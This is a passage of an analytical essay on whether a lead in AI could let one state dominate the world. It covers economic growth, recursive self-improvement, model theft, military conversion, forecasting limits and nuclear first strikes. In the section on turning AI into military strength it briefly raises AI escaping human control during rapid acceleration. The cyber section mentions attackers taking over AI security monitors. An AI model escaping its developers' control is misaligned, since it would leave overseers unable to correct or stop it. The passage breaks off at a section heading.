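Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, considers a route to domination that needs no war in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today, countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do most work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would get faster as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with the formula

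Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The table applies it to two blocs that neither trade with each other nor copy each other's technology.

| Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller bloc nearly triples its output and still becomes almost irrelevant. No economy could follow this formula for long, because it has output reaching infinity at a fixed date, but it shows how a modest lead could grow without anyone falling into poverty.

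A country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world alone, because otherwise the other countries could trade together and outgrow it. The United States has about 25%. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70%. America and its allies together already produce more than half. A bloc might hesitate to shut out other countries, though, because that would set a precedent for a majority within the bloc to shut out the minority. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

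Davidson takes the spread of technology much more seriously. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. If an AI system taught German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, for example, Germany would have the robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to block a huge number of profitable sales. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way to do this is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips.

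An economic lead might also be temporary, because others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of what technology allows. Davidson suggests the leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

Davidson considers a single company less likely to succeed. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines. A company that began with $1 trillion would need nine doublings to overtake it. If the company's AI lead lasted nine months, its robots and factories would have to double every month, but he expects doubling to take about a year soon after AGI arrives. He later gave the company better odds because its AI would keep improving in the meantime.

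In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Winter-Levy objected that economic size doesn't bring control over a nuclear-armed state. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate terms to either. Davidson replied that a country so far ahead would eventually have the technology to remove a rival's second-strike capability. That may be true, but then outgrowing the world would lead to domination only if the leader could also win the military contest that economic growth was supposed to avoid.

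### Is the feedback strong enough?

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In the paper's model, better AI adds to research effort, research makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces better AI.

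One estimate is that a 1% gain in training efficiency raises AI capability by about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Each point seems to raise research productivity by about 9%, so the 1% gain adds about 0.6% to research effort. Assuming that efficiency eventually rises by 1% for every 1% of extra effort, the original gain produces a further gain of only 0.6%, and the acceleration dies away. The acceleration would sustain itself if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%.

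Between two countries that share nothing, a seven-month lead would become a smaller gap in capability if they were below that break-even point and had no growth in researchers or chips, because progress would slow down. Above the break-even point, progress would speed up and the gap would widen.

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough, and one different input would reverse the result. They assume that training efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate that it grows tenfold a year. Using that figure lowers the break-even point from 15% to about 7%, below their 9% estimate.

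The 9% also seems to be rising. In a survey by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview put the figure at roughly four times. Anthropic engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

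None of these figures measures discoveries. An engineer who produces eight times as much code may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If AI generates ideas faster than the company can test them, the supply of chips will limit progress.

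AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing power. If AI eliminated the computing needed for one step and left the other unchanged, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this sort of unevenness to cause growth spurts that later stall.

The feedback could also be strong in AI research and weak elsewhere. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and much of mathematics. A country's algorithms might therefore improve rapidly without comparable progress in, say, its torpedoes, which engineers have to test in the sea.

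### How followers catch up

A follower can copy what the leader had to discover. Davidson's example is o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's announcement included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power for reasoning. Davidson believes the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

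Companies can also train their models on the answers a rival's model gives to paying customers, a method called distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up. They also observed in 2025 that talented staff still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that many frontier models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download them.

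Open models have kept improving, and one, Kimi K3, has completed a simulated network attack. A state that can download such a model can follow the leader in AI at some distance without espionage.

A rival could narrow the leader's advantage by stealing its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale whose top level can withstand high-priority operations by well-resourced states. In 2025, observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three. Suppose capability doubles every month, and a rival that would otherwise be seven months behind steals the leader's newest model every three months. The leader would then never be more than 8 times as capable as the rival, rather than 128 times.

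Someone who stole an AI system would still need enough chips to run it and enough skill to improve it. AI might also help companies find and fix their security flaws. If AI did most of the research, fewer people would know the important secrets, so a departing employee would take less to a competitor. But anyone who stole the AI system would get both the existing research and a system that could do more of it.

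The leader may try to stop its rivals from catching up. A commenter on Davidson's essay argued that the first group to reach superintelligence would use a six-month lead to slow everyone else down, by sabotage or political manoeuvring. Davidson thought this was the strongest argument that a company could outgrow the rest of the world. But followers can use sabotage too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an attack on a data centre could stop work there almost at once. Data centres are large and hard to hide, so the leader may have more to lose from mutual sabotage.

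### Turning better AI into military strength

Even if a lead survives copying and sabotage, the armed forces still have to put it to use. Rendall and his co-authors note the sceptics' point that brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. An army also has to train its soldiers, change its tactics and find out what breaks in the field.

These delays matter because the outcome of a war depends on the strength a state can field. Suppose an AI system's capability doubles every month, but factories and training limit military strength to doubling once a year. A seven-month lead then makes the leader's AI 128 times as capable but its military only 1.5 times as strong, which gives it a 60% chance of winning if r is 1.

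Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view of Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Suppose the leader designs a better drone seven months before its rival and builds 1,000 a day. It will have about 210,000 before the rival builds any. If the rival then builds 2,000 a day, it will catch up in another seven months. The leader has an opportunity until then, but only if it is willing to fight.

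Some military advantages don't need new factories. A cyberweapon costs almost nothing to copy, and better software could improve drones that an army already owns. An AI lead could therefore affect cyber operations long before it affected the number of ships. Robots that could build more robots would remove much of the delay in production, which is why the doubling time of physical capital matters so much in Davidson's analysis.

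The leader also has to control its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a very rapid acceleration would make this harder, because developers would have less time to study each system before the next one replaced it. If the AI escaped human control, no state would have the advantage, however large the leader's lead had been.

To account for all their doubts about a decisive lead, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. That equals the payoff when neither side races, so a state in their revised game gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

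### How long would a lead have to be?

The lag formula and Tullock's formula together show how far ahead a state must be to have a 99% chance of winning. The table assumes that a state's strength doubles as fast as its AI capability.

| Decisiveness (r) | Strength doubles every 4 months | Strength doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53 months | 13 months |
| 1 | 27 months | 6.6 months |
| 2 | 13 months | 3.3 months |
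| 5 | 5.3 months | 1.3 months |

If r is 5, a seven-month lead is enough even at the slower pace. If r is 1, it is enough only if the leader's strength doubles about every month, which no country could manage with today's factories.

Unless the contest is already very decisive, a small lead could make victory nearly certain only if the feedback from AI to AI research passed the break-even point in skills that matter in war as well as in coding. The leader would also have to make most of the progress itself and keep it secret, which would be hard, judging by how quickly others imitated o1. It would need robots or factories that could turn designs into weapons before the rival caught up, and it would have to stay in control of its AI.

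Even a lead that gives a 99% chance of winning falls short of certainty, which would require a rival with no way left to catch up, sabotage the leader or retaliate. A nuclear-armed state might need only a few surviving missiles to retaliate.

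## How far can better AI predict and steer a conflict?

A state that always knew what its rival would do next could win with a much smaller lead. Many people hope that AI will provide this foresight, and several AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters.

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). The system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to extrapolate since then.

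The forecasting website Metaculus runs a more direct contest between ten professionals and the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
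| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead over the bots in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck, although four professionals finished above every individual bot. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI forecasters took first, second and fifth place in the separate Metaculus Cup that September.

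Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI has matched human forecasters. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that AI systems anchored to market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. It also says AI hasn't equalled its forecasters in client work, though it admits the sample is small. It cites professional forecasters' large lead on Metaculus, but Wilson's figures show that this lead has almost disappeared.

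Even a forecaster with accurate probabilities will often be surprised, because about 30% of the events it gives a 70% chance won't happen. An enemy would also try to mislead the forecaster, which nobody does in a forecasting tournament. The main military gain may be in the number of forecasts, because an AI system can keep thousands up to date and a team of ten people can't.

Better forecasters can also predict events further ahead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. How much further ahead AI could forecast depends on what it is forecasting.

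### Errors that double

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences in the starting state grow until they ruin the forecast, even though the system follows fixed rules. Suppose an army's staff are forecasting an enemy column's position, and their reserves can cope as long as the forecast is accurate to within 32 km. If the error starts at e kilometres and doubles every day, the forecast remains useful for log₂(32/e) days.

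| Error at the start | Forecast remains useful for |
|---|---|
| 1 km | 5 days |
| 100 m | 8.3 days |
| 10 m | 11.6 days |
| 1 m | 15 days |

Measuring the column's position a thousand times as precisely makes the forecast last only three times as long. A 30-day forecast would need a starting error of about 0.03 mm, and a column of trucks doesn't have a position that exact.

Better AI can reduce the starting error by getting more information from the same sensors, but each halving of the error extends the useful forecast by only one day. The doubling time matters much more. If the error doubled every ten days, a forecast that started with an error of 1 km would stay useful for 50 days. Nobody appears to have measured a doubling time for wars, and it probably varies.

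The historian Alan Beyerchen, in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992), cites the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who called a system stable if a tiny change now makes only a tiny difference later, and unstable if it can make a large one. Wars contain both kinds of situation. An army outnumbered 20 to 1 on open ground will almost certainly lose whether or not it rains, but rain might decide a battle between near equals. Chaos is therefore a stronger objection to predicting the course of a war in detail than to predicting that a vastly superior side will win.

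### How more troops can lead to defeat

*Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, a RAND study by Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), showed that giving a side more troops in a combat model can make it do worse, even when the model is very simple and has no randomness. This happened because the model's commanders decided whether to send reinforcements based on how the battle was going. The result is a problem for the many military analysts who trust models to show which of two forces would do better, though few claim that models can predict a battle exactly.

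A smaller example shows how this works. Each day, each side destroys enemy units equal to a tenth of its own strength that morning. A side retreats in the evening if it has lost more than 30% of its starting force. Red starts with 100 units. If Red finds one morning that Blue outnumbers it by 5 to 4 or more, it sends for 50 more units, which arrive two mornings later.

| Blue's starting force | When Red sends for help | Result |
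|---|---|---|
| 115 | Never | Red retreats on the third evening |
| 125 | First morning | Blue retreats on the fourth evening |
| 160 | First morning | Red retreats on the second evening, before help arrives |

With 115 units, Blue wears Red down without ever alarming it enough to send for help. With 125, Red sends for help at once, and Blue can't beat it in the two days before 50 more units arrive. Red still has 76 units on the second evening, so the next morning it has 126 against Blue's 106.

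Dewar and his co-authors found that such reversals can be widespread and that larger, more complex models also produce them. In a study for the Pentagon's 1997 defence review, Saeger and Hinch found that more capability sometimes led to worse outcomes in the model they used.

Later writers disagreed about what to do. Some proposed adding chance to the models so that analysts could compare average results. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, found that the effect depends on where the chance is added and how much. In the example above, Blue would still lose with 125 units if each day's losses varied by a unit or two. But if Red's reinforcements were equally likely to take one, two or three days, Blue would win a third of the time.

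Some of the instability may also come from the computers rather than from war itself. Palmore identified chaos in the computation as one cause. Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver complained in *Combat Modeling Issues* that modellers too often argued over labels such as "deterministic" and "Lanchester" instead of the details.

An AI system that knew Red's rules could easily work out that Blue should bring 115 or 160 units rather than 125. In a real war, though, the rule for sending reinforcements may exist only in the head of the enemy commander, who can change it.

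### Friction and indirect effects

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who fought in the Napoleonic Wars, used the word "friction" for the countless small difficulties that separate real war from war on paper, such as fog that hides the enemy until it is too late or rain that stops a battalion from arriving. Beyerchen argues that Clausewitz understood war as nonlinear, meaning that effects needn't be proportional to their causes. For example, a battalion's late arrival may make no difference or may lose the battle.

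Beyerchen also finds three kinds of chance in Clausewitz, following the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Some events are random, and some are large effects of causes too small to notice. Others surprise people who left out something important when they simplified the problem. AI can probably help most with this last kind, since it can track far more factors than a human staff can. It could also reduce some friction directly, for example by rerouting fuel trucks as soon as a bridge closes.

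The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *System Effects* (1997) that when states are closely connected, an action against one changes what the others do, and these indirect effects can outweigh the direct one. Better staff work wouldn't remove this difficulty. Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898, partly to make Britain more accommodating. Britain instead built more ships and settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia. A good forecaster might have predicted the shipbuilding, but predicting the new alignment required working out how several governments would react to one another's reactions. A state that used an AI lead to coerce one rival could similarly face a coalition.

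### Thickening the fog

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Eye to Eye in AI* (2022) that AI can lift the "fog of war" by combining and interpreting information quickly. In *Military Deception* (2019), Geist and Blumenthal had already argued that technologies of misdirection were winning. They predicted "fog of war machines", automated planners that work out how best to confuse an enemy.

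AI may not be able to learn to spot the fakes, as Geist and Blumenthal explain in the full version of their article, on War on the Rocks. A detector has to learn the subtle statistical differences between fake and real signals, so it needs examples of real ones. An army can keep those scarce, and it can also add signs of fakery to its genuine radio traffic.

Cheap fakes can defeat an accurate detector. Suppose an army has 10 real command posts and 990 fake ones, and the enemy's AI classifies each correctly 95% of the time. The AI will flag about 59 sites, of which 16% are real. If its accuracy rises to 99%, half of the flagged sites will be real. If the army then increases the number of fakes tenfold, only 9% of the flagged sites will be real. The deception works only if the enemy can't afford to attack every flagged site, so it depends on whether fakes are cheaper than the weapons used against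 them.

An army that relies on AI also gives its enemy something new to attack. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (Layton, 2021) observes that AI is good at finding hidden things but can be fooled. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, notes that researchers have paid little attention to what happens when someone disrupts or manipulates military AI. The state with the better AI may have more to lose from such attacks, because it will probably have handed more decisions to AI.

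### Four military competitions

In the 2026 RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and six co-authors ask how AI will affect the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence. They call their assessment preliminary. It rests mainly on reasoning and simple models, so it is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for estimating odds.

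Quantity is likely to gain on quality, because AI makes cheap uncrewed aircraft more capable. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives the example of 300 superb autonomous jets, able to destroy nine enemy aircraft for each jet lost, against 950 cheaper drones. By Lanchester's square law, the jets' fighting strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left. By the report's estimate, China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s. A state with inferior aircraft could therefore compensate by building more of them, unless the AI leader also had more factories.

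Burdette and his co-authors expect AI to make finding easier but think that sophisticated deception can keep the contest between hiding and finding open. One reason they give is that combining reports from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. If three sensors each report 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match up the reports. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because computers can often find a good answer without checking every possibility, and a good answer may be all a commander needs. But a clever hider would try to create the cases that are hardest to solve.

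The report expects armies that use AI to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them. It doesn't expect a single machine general, or swarms that make their own decisions, to replace this. Headquarters and front-line units each know things the other doesn't, and smarter machines at both levels wouldn't change that.

In cyber conflict, the authors think AI will help defenders more in the long run, largely by letting programmers write software with fewer flaws. They still expect attackers to keep some ability to break in, and an attacker who took over an AI security monitor could gain access to the whole network. Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the first state to use AI in cyber conflict will have a "significant but perishable" advantage, because it can fix its own systems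 or plant hidden access in a rival's before the rival does the same.

The report advises the United States not to plan on an unassailable first-mover advantage in AI, according to Homeland Security News Wire's reprint of its findings. This is sensible advice for facing a sophisticated rival that adapts, which is the case the report addresses. It applies less to a rival too weak or too slow to build the decoys and drones.

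### Prediction and judgement

A government can't decide what to do from a forecast alone, even a perfect one. Suppose an AI system estimates a 70% chance that a convoy is military. If the commander thinks hitting a civilian convoy would be four times as bad as hitting a military one would be good, he should attack only when the chance is above 80%. Better AI can make the 70% estimate more accurate, but the factor of four is a value judgement.

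The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay build on this distinction in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue that when AI makes prediction easier, good data and sound judgement become more valuable, because predictions are of little use without them. AI should therefore do best at tasks with plentiful data and clear aims, such as scheduling maintenance, and worse at strategy, where data are scarce and people disagree about the aims. They also expect enemies to attack the data and the judgement.

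Goldman and Grossman (2026) similarly argue in *From Data to Victory* that armed forces are "racing to deploy AI" when they should be racing for analytic superiority, which includes collecting the right data and getting models into working military systems. If they are right, a state could have the best AI model and still make worse decisions than its rival.

### Control without prediction

The best reply to these arguments is that a state doesn't need to predict a conflict to control it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the underlying point with the chess champion Garry Kasparov in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). An ordinary player can easily predict that Kasparov will win, but can't predict his moves, because anyone who could would play as well as he does.

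Yudkowsky's argument about predicting someone more intelligent than oneself implies that our inability to describe how a superintelligence would win a war is poor evidence that it couldn't. The superintelligence might not be able to describe it in advance either, just as a driver doesn't know which roads will be blocked but can change his route when he gets there.

Feedback of this kind can keep errors small even when a conflict is chaotic. In the example of the enemy column, a forecast with a 1 km starting error was useless after five days. If the staff get a fresh sighting every morning that is accurate to 1 km, the error never grows beyond 2 km, however long the war lasts. But if each sighting takes five days to reach them, its error has grown to 32 km by the time it arrives. AI that shortens the time between seeing and acting could therefore be worth more than AI that forecasts further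 ahead.

A strong side can also remove its rival's options, so it has less need to predict what the rival will do. Strong chess players often win by leaving the opponent without a good move, and a navy that blockades a country's only port doesn't need to predict which ship will try to leave. Unlike forecasting, removing options also works against a rival that chooses at random.

But people are confident in Kasparov because he won many games under the same rules, where both players could see every piece. No AI system has a record like that in war. Even a long record can mislead, as KataGo showed when it lost to a much weaker Go program.

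A rival state can also do things that a chess opponent can't, such as finding allies or threatening nuclear war. An AI system could respond to these moves as they came, but there might be no good response. In matching pennies, for example, no strategy can expect to win more than half the time against an opponent who chooses by a hidden coin toss.

Feedback also works only when mistakes are small enough to correct. A thermostat works because a room can be slightly too cold for ten minutes without harm. A dominant state that had already disarmed its rivals could similarly watch for signs of rearmament and step in early, without having to foresee who would try it or when. But a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival may get only one attempt, and if it misses some of the missiles, it will find out only when the rival launches them, too late to correct the mistake.

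## Could an AI lead disarm a nuclear-armed rival?

A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable all of a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. It is the hardest test of whether an AI lead is decisive, because a rival that lost 295 of its 300 warheads could still destroy five of the attacker's cities.

As long as both sides can retaliate, nuclear weapons limit what a stronger state can achieve. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on "the balance of nerves", meaning which side is more willing to risk nuclear war. A weak state can therefore hold out against a much stronger one when the weak state cares more about what is at stake, such as its own territory.

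An AI lead could remove the protection a rival gets from its nuclear weapons if it let a state destroy all of them, block the order to fire them, or intercept any missiles that survived an attack. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025), reprinted from *Foreign Affairs*, concludes that all three will remain very difficult even with AI. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a state with a large enough lead could disarm a rival in the 2030s.

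### Finding and destroying the weapons

Missiles in underground silos can't move, so their survival depends on thick concrete and the attacker's poor aim. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now. If misses are independent, an attacker who wanted a 99% chance of destroying one silo would have needed 49 warheads in 1985 and needs two now. Better guidance produced this change before an AI race became a concern.

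Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which move around and hide under nets, under bridges or in tunnels. AI could help to find them, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. It could also shrink the area that an attacker would have to bombard. But Russia and China have cheap countermeasures, such as covering roads with netting or building decoys. They can also make the trucks faster, since a truck that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large by the time a missile arrives.

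Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so if an attacker missed only one, the retaliation would probably be too destructive for the attack to count as a victory. AI might detect a submarine by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. A navy can respond by jamming the sensors, playing recordings of submarines from decoys, or keeping its real submarines in guarded waters near home.

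Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the detection of missile submarines and missile trucks to remain a matter of probability. They cite Tom Stefanick, who thinks the submarines will stay reliable for at least another 20 years. Even if computers could combine all the sensor reports, an attacker would have to locate every submarine and every truck at the same time.

### Blocking the order to retaliate

Weapons that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their crews to fire. The American network for detecting attacks and sending such orders has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and command aircraft. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten networks like this, and the hardest to assess, because their weaknesses and defences are secret.

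A cyberattack would probably delay retaliation rather than prevent it. Even a delay could help the attacker by giving it more time to hunt for missile trucks and submarines. But the attacker would need to stay in the rival's network undetected for a long time, and a rival that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

Nuclear states have also prepared to retaliate after losing their leaders. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. Winter-Levy says it was designed to trigger retaliation automatically, while Pimpale says it passed the decision to people in a bunker. *Artificial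 Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Because of this uncertainty, an attacker would have to plan for the worst case.

### Intercepting the missiles that survive

The United States has 44 interceptors that can defend it against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike*. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it would run out after 11 warheads. Assuming misses are independent, it would have only a 63% chance of stopping all 11.

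Building more interceptors has been a losing strategy because they cost more than the missiles they are supposed to stop. Pimpale measures this with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to neutralise each dollar the other spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, defence would become cheaper than attack.

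Decoys could reverse that result. If each missile released ten decoys that the defence couldn't tell from the warhead, the defence would need at least 11 interceptors per missile, at a cost of $1.1 million. Winter-Levy expects AI to get better at recognising decoys, but it would have to learn from data about the rival's missiles. The rival could hide that data or run misleading missile tests.

Interceptors in orbit could strike a missile soon after launch, before it released any decoys. But only the few passing near the launch site could reach it in time. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors spread around the Earth. If that figure is right, the constellation of about 100,000 that Pimpale envisages could stop about 60 such missiles launched together. That is far fewer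 than a large arsenal holds, but it might be enough to stop what was left of one. The essay adds that modern missiles that accelerate faster would require many times as many interceptors.

A rival could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles. Winter-Levy points out that a state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into enemy territory in advance.

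### How close to perfect must the attack be?

Suppose a rival has 300 warheads. An attack has a 98% chance of destroying each one, and missile defences have a 90% chance of intercepting each survivor. Each warhead then has a 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2%, chance of getting through. The chance that none gets through is 0.998^300, or about 55%.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Chance of intercepting each survivor | Chance that none gets through | With a 5% chance of common-cause failure |
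|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | No defence | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 90% | 55% | 52% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 92% |

The right-hand column adds a 5% chance of a hidden error that would certainly let at least one warhead through, such as a targeting system mistaking a whole class of decoys for real launchers. Only better knowledge of the rival could raise the figures in that column above 95%.

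Missile defence greatly changes the result in this example. Without it, an attack that destroys 98% of the warheads leaves six on average and almost always leaves at least one. So Pimpale seems right that a disarming strike would also need strong missile defences, unless the strike were almost flawless.

The example treats each warhead separately, but many warheads share a submarine. Suppose the attacker is certain to destroy everything except one submarine, which carries 100 of the 300 warheads and escapes 6% of the time. The attack still destroys 98% of the arsenal on average. With 90% interception, the attacker has a 94% chance of escaping all retaliation, compared with 55% in the earlier example. But if the submarine escapes, about ten warheads will get through. An analyst who reported only the 98% average would leave out the most important information, which is how likely retaliation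 is and how large it would be.

### Why an attacker could not be sure

The percentages in the table are assumptions. A real attacker would have to estimate them from tests of individual missiles and sensors, because it could not test a simultaneous attack on every submarine, truck and silo. Normally, someone who wanted to be 95% confident that an operation worked at least 99% of the time would need about 300 successful trials in a row.

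Simulations can only partly replace realistic tests. They could show whether the attacker's own forces would arrive on time, but a simulation of the rival's command network would be only as good as the attacker's information about it. A realistic test against the network itself might look like the start of a war.

Lalwani asks what would happen if someone told the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. She doubts that he would simply accept the claim. He would have good reason to hesitate, since the system could be certain only if it had overcome every countermeasure, and it could not count any it had failed to detect. To act on the claim, he would have to launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons.

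Uncertainty about success is most likely to deter a leader who is content with the way things are. A leader who expected to lose everything by waiting might accept much worse odds, so uncertainty alone can't guarantee that nobody will ever try to disarm a rival.

### Pimpale's case for a surprise attack

Much of the sceptics' argument concerns a rival on high alert, with its trucks dispersed and its submarines at sea. Pimpale instead considers an attack in peacetime, when most of the rival's weapons would be in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons, all at known locations. The attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea.

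The attacker would also have to act before the rival could fire. Pimpale estimates that some of the attacker's missiles could arrive in under ten minutes, while the rival's leaders would need more than 15 to assess a warning and order a response. Cheap missile defences would then intercept any surviving missiles the rival launched. He thinks a state could build all this within two to five years of gaining a sufficient AI lead. His scenario requires AI that can automate most engineering work, but it doesn't require superintelligence.

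His argument depends heavily on costs, and his evidence for a large fall in them is mixed. At two space-launch companies he examined, research and development took 28% to 48% of spending, and administration took another 21% or 22%. Most of this is office work that AI might do. But even if AI made all research, development and administration free, production would still take 31% of current spending at one company and 51% at the other. Total costs would fall by a factor of about three at the first and two at the second. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut production costs by about two-thirds at the first and four-fifths at the second.

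Mass production might provide some of that saving. Pimpale points out that a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers testing and development, which manufacturers have to recover from a few sales. A tenfold fall in costs is therefore possible, but it would only bring his $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile it was meant to stop. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold fall.

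The plan also seems hard to carry out by surprise, because a rival that saw the leader put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit would have strong reason to disperse its trucks and send more submarines to sea. Pimpale recognises that an attacker would have to choose between preparing secretly and preparing openly. He suggests that it could disguise some military satellites as civilian ones, though he admits spies might expose this. Secrecy is much easier when a state only uses AI to analyse intelligence it already collects. Winter-Levy worries about this case because the rival might not learn of the breakthrough in time to respond.

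A rival could also build many weapons in two to five years. According to Pentagon estimates that Pimpale cites, China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025. If the rival in the example above doubled its arsenal from 300 to 600, the chance that none of its weapons got through would fall from 55% to 30%, as long as the attacker's weapons and defences performed as before.

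Pimpale replies that the leader could expand its own forces more cheaply and overcome each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent new ones. The size of this advantage depends on the rival. Russia has no significant AI industry, and he expects its armed forces to use open models several years behind the best. China has advanced AI of its own, and he estimates that the United States leads it by only about seven months. Neither rival would need advanced AI to dig tunnels or build decoys, and Pimpale agrees that a state could do both fairly quickly.

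Disarming one rival would still fall short of a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. If the United States had independent 92% chances of disarming China and Russia, it would have an 85% chance of disarming both. It would have to attack both at once, because otherwise the second would be on full alert. China would face a similar difficulty if it attacked the United States, since Britain and France have promised to treat such an attack as an attack on themselves.

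### How a frightened rival might respond

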